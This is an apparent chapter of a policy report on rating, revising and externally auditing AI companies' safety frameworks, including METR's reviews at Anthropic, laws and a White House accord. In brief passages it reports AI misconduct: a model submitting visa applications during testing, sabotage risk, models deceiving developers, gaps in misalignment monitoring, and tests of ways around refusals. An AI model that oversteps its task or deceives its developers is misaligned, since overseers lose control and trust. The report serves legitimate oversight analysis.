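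Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, other companies agreed to publish similar frameworks. Each framework was to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed one.

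Outsiders could easily check whether companies had kept their promise to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that by late 2025, 12 companies had kept it and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. In June 2026, Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework of their own.

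### SaferAI's scores for 12 frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit research organisation. They adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, weighted them by importance, and grouped them into four dimensions that count equally. Companies could score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and earned more for saying they "will" do something than for saying they "may consider" it. Like RDR, SaferAI published the evidence behind every score.

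Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. The Emirati company G42 scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. The median was 18, and Cohere came last with 8. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 percent.

| Dimension | What the company should explain | Median | Best of the 12 on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | How it finds known and unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
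| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk it accepts, and how it measures that | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | What safeguards it will use, and how it checks them | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who can challenge them | 20% | 75% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices. The 54 percent figure is a more realistic benchmark, because at least one company has already made each of the promises behind it. But it probably overstates what a leading AI company could easily promise. Taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion also selects for generous scoring. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five with the most capable models. Such a company gives up little by making strict promises if its models are unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold soon.

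G42 received some of those top scores, including 90 percent for promising annual external audits. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, a conflict of interest that Stelling and colleagues disclose.

Companies have the least excuse for their governance scores, because banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors. Eight of the 12 companies scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audits. Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

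### Evidence that companies kept their White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight earlier commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They checked each of the 16 companies against these, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76 percent of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

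OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 percent. Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. The average was 53 percent, and Apple scored lowest, with 13. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so differences between the companies probably explain more of the gap than the first group's extra two months.

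The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another, but only the lower figure fits the results they describe. Three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, for a total of eight out of 48 possible points, or about 17 percent. The next weakest area was rewards for reporting flaws, where the companies averaged 34 percent.

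The companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent, but those that made no audio or image models got full credit. The four indicators for marking make up 13 percent of the total score, so such a company would have tied with Apple, which scored 13 percent, even if it had published nothing.

Despite the study's title, a point means only that a company published evidence of a relevant step. All 16 companies earned a point for reporting what their models can do, which they would probably have done anyway to attract customers. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. RDR had counted Messenger's default encryption as an improvement. The same decision can help a company meet one commitment and make another harder to meet, and a yes-or-no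 indicator does not record that conflict.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their frameworks. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms, whistleblowing and plans for controlling highly advanced AI. Besides company documents, they used news reports, results of safety tests on models, and a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged their grades.

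| Company | Overall grade (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | No |

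The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's score directly, because it fills gaps in the public record and is itself one of the ten indicators for information sharing. xAI, which had answered before but did not this time, fell from fourth place to seventh.

That fall may have other causes too. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use to the current harms area, where xAI got an F. Reviewers cited reports that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. As with RDR's rankings, a lower grade does not necessarily mean a company's conduct got worse between editions.

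Another indicator gives companies credit for endorsing a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it would be safe and controllable. A company could reject that policy and still keep all its own safety promises. Readers also cannot tell how much the experts disagreed, because the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a newer ranking on 1 December that tests models instead of grading companies. It measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, using four public tests and one that applies common tricks for getting around refusals. Because the ranking counts harmless requests, a model that refuses everything can't score well. The European hate speech tests lacked this safeguard.

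This test measures conduct, so a company cannot improve its result by rewriting a policy. But it covers only a small part of what a company promises in its framework. Testers can ask a model for help with a crime, but they cannot observe whether executives would delay a profitable release after a worrying internal test.

### Why the same company gets different scores

| Company | White House commitments (evidence to 2024) | SaferAI (2025) | AI Safety Index (2026) |
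|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83 percent from Wang and colleagues and 33 percent from SaferAI are compatible because the two studies set very different standards. Wang and colleagues gave a full point for the minimum they thought the public could accept, whereas SaferAI gave full marks only for exemplary practice.

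Whether Meta or Google ranks higher depends on what evidence the researchers use. SaferAI scored only the frameworks and put Meta one point ahead as a result. Meta had described in more detail how its models might cause a catastrophe and how it would monitor them after release, while Google relied more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, another ranking, also counted safety research and other evidence, and gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The AI Safety Index also ranks Google higher. A one-point difference in SaferAI's scores means little, since changing a judgement from "partially" to "moderately" addressed can move the score for a single criterion by 25 points.

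The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators to grade the frameworks, but its experts placed Google slightly ahead of Meta. The experts chose their own weights and read newer documents, because both companies had revised their frameworks in April 2026.

Z.ai finished above xAI in the AI Safety Index even though xAI has a safety framework and Z.ai does not. xAI got the better grade for its framework, but Z.ai did better on current harms. The separate grades are therefore a better guide than the total to whether a company has written down its safety rules.

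Anthropic and OpenAI took the first two places in all three studies. The studies' agreement is weaker confirmation of this result than it seems, because they used many of the same company documents, and SaferAI gave the Future of Life Institute the evidence it had collected.

### What silence can mean

A company that publishes nothing about a promise may be breaking it, may be keeping it without saying so, or may have little to do under it. The companies that scored zero on protecting model weights probably include all three kinds. Describing security measures in detail could help a thief, and some of the companies that signed the White House commitments mostly do not develop models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published something about their security, so companies do not need to stay completely silent.

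A company that offers rewards for reporting flaws has good reason to publicize them, since they attract reports only if people know about them. Silence about such rewards is therefore better evidence of inaction. Eight of the 16 companies scored zero on this measure.

Scores based on public documents can also be too high. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model and its test results, although it had promised in its framework to share such results. Because they scored only the framework, xAI could still get credit for the promise. They acknowledge that they may overrate companies with detailed promises and poor follow-through, and underrate careful companies that publish little. The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence but still has to assume that official company reports are true.

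### How companies have revised their frameworks

A company can also change the document it has promised to follow. According to the institute's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause by July 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting alternative.

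Anthropic made the best-known change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which no longer commits the company to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute describes the new position as a promise to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

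The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. The company said it had tried to do both in earlier versions, and that their capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Stelling and colleagues contrast this public explanation with other companies' unexplained changes. One of the institute's reviewers was harsher, judging that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

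The old promise also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. But Anthropic had to justify doing so as an exception to a rule, and it no longer has that rule. After the change, it kept its place and its C+ in the AI Safety Index and had the highest grade for its framework.

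Two months later, on 29 April 2026, Anthropic strengthened another part of the policy. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, can now request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers Anthropic picks, according to Anthropic's list of changes. Companies in the Global Network Initiative (GNI) can pick their assessors without such approval. But this safeguard is weaker than having an outside body choose the reviewer, because the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance.

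Google DeepMind and xAI both loosened their wording in 2025, and Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for either revision.

| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google: threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| Google: the written argument that a model is safe | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
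| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to testing | No commitment |
| xAI: telling law enforcement | Will notify "immediately" | "may notify" |

Google's old research threshold included a figure that outsiders could at least try to check against evidence, and the new one does not. Google also widened its framework, which by April 2026 covered manipulation, models that pursue the wrong goals, and models used only inside the company. A total score can fail to show that the framework covers more risks while one of its thresholds has become vaguer.

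A company can make its framework's wording vaguer without becoming less careful. It may have learned that a threshold was badly designed, or it may have changed only what it tells the public. Companies also have a growing legal reason to write "may" instead of "will", since California can now fine them for violating their own frameworks.

xAI's framework shows why earlier versions are worth keeping. The company's draft, published in February 2025, set specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds, though it kept numerical limits for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. A researcher who read only the final version would not have known that the earlier thresholds had existed.

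Scores also go out of date quickly because companies often revise their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute graded version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Axios reported the grades on 7 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect the next day.

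## Giving outside auditors access to AI companies

Researchers who score safety frameworks from public documents cannot verify a company's account of its own tests. Since 2025, some AI companies have let a few outsiders check parts of that account by reading unpublished reports and questioning staff. Anthropic has given them desks in its offices.

### Who looks inside

Government institutes mostly test models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have examined models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order inviting companies to give American security agencies up to 30 days with their most cyber-capable models before launch. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for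 Frontier Models* (2026). Such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous, but not whether the company followed its own framework in deciding to release it.

Much of the published work on companies' own safety claims comes from METR, the nonprofit that compared the 12 frameworks. METR is funded by donations and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, and to combine the results into public assessments of the industry.

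Commercial firms are newer to this work. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, much as government supervisors work inside some banks. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. Anthropic then announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it had chosen Accenture, a consulting company, as an evaluator.

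METR's staff followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, and mentions early talks with the AI company Hugging Face. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

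Anthropic first tried an outside review of this kind in 2025, on a report about the risk that two of its models would commit sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not have held up if a company had tried to game the review.

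In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report with a section on automated R&D, the use of AI to do AI research, which could make AI advance faster than people can make it safe. In May METR (2026) publicly rejected the section's argument, writing, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the results were little evidence of the overall level of risk.

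METR had good reason to distrust such surveys. In an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19 percent.

The February report also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. But METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

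For its next report, in August, Anthropic gave METR much more information, including a private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (credit for running its models).

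METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could publish this disagreement, but it could not make Anthropic act on it.

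The private report also differed from the public one. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

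The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the company's doubt, which nobody could have learned about from the published report. This omission is a stronger argument for inside access than any number of interviews, because it is a specific point on which a careful reader would have been overconfident.

But access did not settle the underlying question. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes values both below and above two, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. An assessor for the Global Network Initiative (GNI) who sees a government demand and the company's reply can at least establish what the company handed over, but nobody yet has an equally firm way to measure how much AI is speeding up research.

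### What Anthropic redacted

When Anthropic announced METR's access, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions, while EconoTimes emphasised that it could still require some redactions. According to METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

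Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. GNI's members can withhold business secrets for a similar reason. The reason is more defensible in Anthropic's case, because a detailed account of how to speed up AI research could help careless companies as well as careful ones. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, because outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or a commercial lead.

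METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it, which makes the redactions easier to judge. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that they are mostly taking METR's word, and on which points, whereas they learn from a GNI report only that access was "sufficient".

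OpenAI kept tighter control over one earlier report. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. In October 2026, METR reported that outsiders with deep access had found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring. That same month, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* described wider monitoring coverage.

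### Who pays, and who can end the access

Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, which takes donations instead of fees, comes closer to meeting these criteria than Accenture does.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some evidence supports Anthropic's preference, since pooled money was one of the changes in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

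Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of the roughly $70 billion Accenture earns annually. Losing the contract would barely affect the company as a whole, though it might matter to the people doing the evaluation. The operational tie is a greater concern because Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and helps other businesses adopt AI. A finding that Claude was unsafe could disrupt Accenture's own work and alarm its clients.

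METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts staff from those companies. SE Gyges (2026) quotes this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Gyges also says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

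METR's record answers part of this criticism. It had already published an unfavourable review of Anthropic when Gyges wrote, and it publicly disagreed with the company again two months later. But the objection about authority stands. A bank cannot send its government supervisors away, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could stop inviting it. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore describes the access accurately but overstates METR's power.

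### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The full duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the company uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When the company releases a model, it must also report how involved outside evaluators were. The law does not require companies to hire an auditor. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

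SB 53 makes it riskier for a company to misdescribe itself, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the company is following its framework. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can and keep the original text for five years. That gives investigators a record to examine later, which Yahoo's critics did not have until a copy of the police notice surfaced.

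New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments, it largely follows California's SB 53, but it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers. That department supervises banks, so it has experience examining companies from the inside, but the act doesn't station its staff in AI companies.

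The European Union comes closest to requiring an outside check. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models. They can skip this if the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for an evaluator and cannot find one. The companies themselves review whether they have followed their own safety frameworks.

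| | Is an outside audit required? | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | The framework, and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | The framework, reports on models, and an annual report from the state office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act and code | No, but signatories agree to outside testing of models, with exceptions | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

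The penalties in California and Europe differ more than the duties do. In California, a $1 million fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue. In Europe, a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, or 3 percent. The European fine is for breaking the act, not the code, but following the code is the easiest way to show compliance with the act. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show compliance by other means.

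European regulators also see more than the public does. Signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, which can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The AI Act gave the European Commission the power to impose fines from 2 August 2026. But the act does not require yearly independent audits of AI developers, as the Digital Services Act does for the largest social media companies.

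### OpenAI and the meaning of "High"

In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore SB 53, when it released the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as having reached the High threshold for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework then required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by deceiving its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

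OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and it judged that this one could not. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune.

The Midas Project could raise the matter because OpenAI had published both the framework and its reasoning about the model. Disclosure gave investigators a definite promise to test, as MacKinnon hoped it would for Ranking Digital Rights (RDR). But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. An outside auditor might have accepted OpenAI's interpretation, but it could also have asked, before the release, whether anyone at the company had interpreted the rule that way before the rule became inconvenient.

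### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which made the first White House commitments in 2023, did not sign.

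The accord is two pages long, one of them for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
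- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, though, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance by the same day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House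 says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The order of the dates is odd, because an auditor hired on 31 December could wait a month for the company to adopt the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The board committee could then hold its first review before the auditor has tested anything. The auditor's job is also uncertain, because it is described in two ways, and a firm could do either job well without doing the other. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, while under the White House statement of 3 December, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety".

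Neither the accord nor the December statement sets rules for who picks the auditors or who pays them. Each company is to "hire" its own, so it will presumably both pick and pay them, as GNI's members do, but GNI at least accredits its assessors. According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who is qualified, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and a company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them.

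Desai runs a company that sells this kind of audit and would probably gain from formal qualifications. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by an auditor who would probably gain too, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both writers have an interest in the outcome, but the undercutting they fear did happen in Gujarat, where many auditors charged less than it cost to take and analyse the samples.

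A good auditor would also need standards to audit against. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the third-party audits in a proposed federal framework relied on methods that did not yet exist. Desai adds that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while audit firms know how to test a company's controls and evidence, and that neither skill is enough to assess everything. The accord allows either an "auditor or evaluator", so a company can choose which of these two areas an outsider examines.

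Under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee, and neither its four layers nor the December deadlines include a public version of the reports. The committee's members are supposed to be independent and may well press for changes. But they owe their duties to the company, and the public might learn only that an audit took place. That would be less than the public gets from a GNI determination, which has its faults but comes with a published sentence.

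The government may learn more about incidents than about audits. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said the task force took its first action after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. The task force then told AI companies to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Officials learn about a failure from an incident report only after it has happened, and only if the company noticed it.

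### How the arrangements compare with GNI's

| | GNI assessors | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Accenture at Anthropic | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents, interviews and about eight cases | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | Comparable to an employee's, with details unsettled | Not defined |
| Payment | The company pays | Donors pay; Anthropic supplies free tokens | Anthropic pays | No rule; each company hires its own |
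| Redaction | The company must permit any non-public information | Anthropic can redact evidence, and METR can disclose that it did | No standard yet | Not defined |
| Verdict | GNI's board votes; no unfavourable result publicly known in 30 assessments | METR publishes its own, including one unfavourable review | None published yet | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |

METR's favourable findings are more informative than GNI's because METR has shown that it will publish unfavourable ones. It rejected Anthropic's argument in May before agreeing in November that the risk was low.

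GNI assesses whether a company is making an effort to keep its promises, but METR mostly judged whether Anthropic's argument about risk was sound. It touched on the company's promises mainly where the two disagreed about the early warning threshold. A company could write an excellent risk report and still break a rule on security or on how it approves a release. Checking whether a company follows those rules is part of the job Amodei described for embedded evaluators. Because they would be there all year, they would also close the gaps between GNI's assessment periods.

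GNI still has an advantage in coverage, because its fourth cycle put 11 companies with varying need for its advice through the same procedure. Anthropic, which volunteered for the closest inspection, already had the highest grade in the AI Safety Index. xAI, which got an F, now has until the end of December to hire an auditor through its owner, SpaceX, on whatever terms SpaceX and the auditor agree.

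## Designing a check on a single AI safety commitment

OpenAI has promised to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and to add safeguards if a model reaches a stated threshold. Checking this promise is a smaller job than auditing a whole company but raises most of the same problems. A design for the check can be tried on a recent case from the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had to act on the strictest part of the promise.

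### The promise and the release of Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two thresholds for a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Before releasing a model that reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must "halt further development" until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

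Staff write up the test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. These reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the group's recommendations.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet new security controls but let other work continue. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical and judged its own safeguards sufficient. It released Astra two days later.

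Those announcements do not settle whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. They give no date for when OpenAI finished specifying its standards for Critical models, and the framework doesn't make clear whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold. If it does, any development that continued before the standards were ready was a breach, but if the duty began only on 1 September, there was probably no breach. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so an auditor would first have to establish which wording applied that August.

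### What counts as a breach

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) judges only good-faith effort, a loose standard that suits its varied members. A check on one company's promise can be stricter. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) suggests translating a framework into controls, which are specific steps a reviewer can mark yes or no. For OpenAI's promise, the controls might look like this.

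| What OpenAI promised | What would be a breach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To test the model before release | No test results dated before the release | Test logs and the Capabilities Report |
| To test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests | Refusals made the model look less capable than it was | Some of the tests, repeated by the auditor |
| To have the advisory group review the results | A release before the group recorded a decision | The group's dated decisions |
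| To have safeguards in place at High | A planned safeguard was not running on release day | System settings and logs |
| To halt development at Critical until standards exist | Training continued before OpenAI had specified the standards | Records of computing use, and the dated standards |

The fourth control covers only whether the safeguards were running. Homewood and colleagues leave the question of whether they were adequate to a different kind of review. Under the framework, OpenAI's staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of ways around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It did not give the required rate in that announcement. An auditor could check whether staff set that rate before they saw the result, which falls between confirming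 that the safeguards were running and judging whether they were adequate.

The table leaves out the release of a model against the advisory group's advice, which many readers would call a breach. OpenAI's leaders can do this without breaking the framework, so an auditor could report it but could not count it as a failure.

Controls take work to write, and to revise whenever the company changes its framework. Staff may also work to the checklist and overlook a danger that isn't on it. That risk is a reason to let the auditor report other concerns, but not to go back to judging effort.

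### Which records to use

An auditor should start with records made at the time of the events, since people can be honestly mistaken, as Yahoo's general counsel said he had been about the Shi Tao case. OpenAI has promised to keep some records of this kind, documenting the reports its advisory group receives and the group's reasoning. The auditor can still use interviews to learn what nobody wrote down. The auditor should choose whom to interview, since one team may not know what another has done, as happened with Yahoo's email scanning. The interviews should also be private. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back if they fear retaliation or stand to gain from a launch.

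The least demanding option is to review organisation charts, board minutes and similar papers. This would take little staff time and expose few secrets, but it might show little more than that OpenAI has an advisory group. The Global Network Initiative's process reviews have much the same weakness.

To learn whether the tests were sound, the auditor must repeat some of them and confirm that customers are using the model that OpenAI tested. After the release, it can also try to get around the safeguards from ordinary accounts. It should not announce these attempts in advance, because European testers found that platforms usually removed more hate speech during official test rounds than at other times. A company's security staff might ban such accounts or threaten the tester with legal action. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends "safe harbors"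 to protect people who test in good faith and follow set rules.

### Which releases to check, and when

GNI's assessors see about eight cases out of what may be thousands, but an AI company makes only a few major releases a year, so an auditor could check all of them. Checking every release would remove both the sampling problem and the company's influence over which cases the auditor sees.

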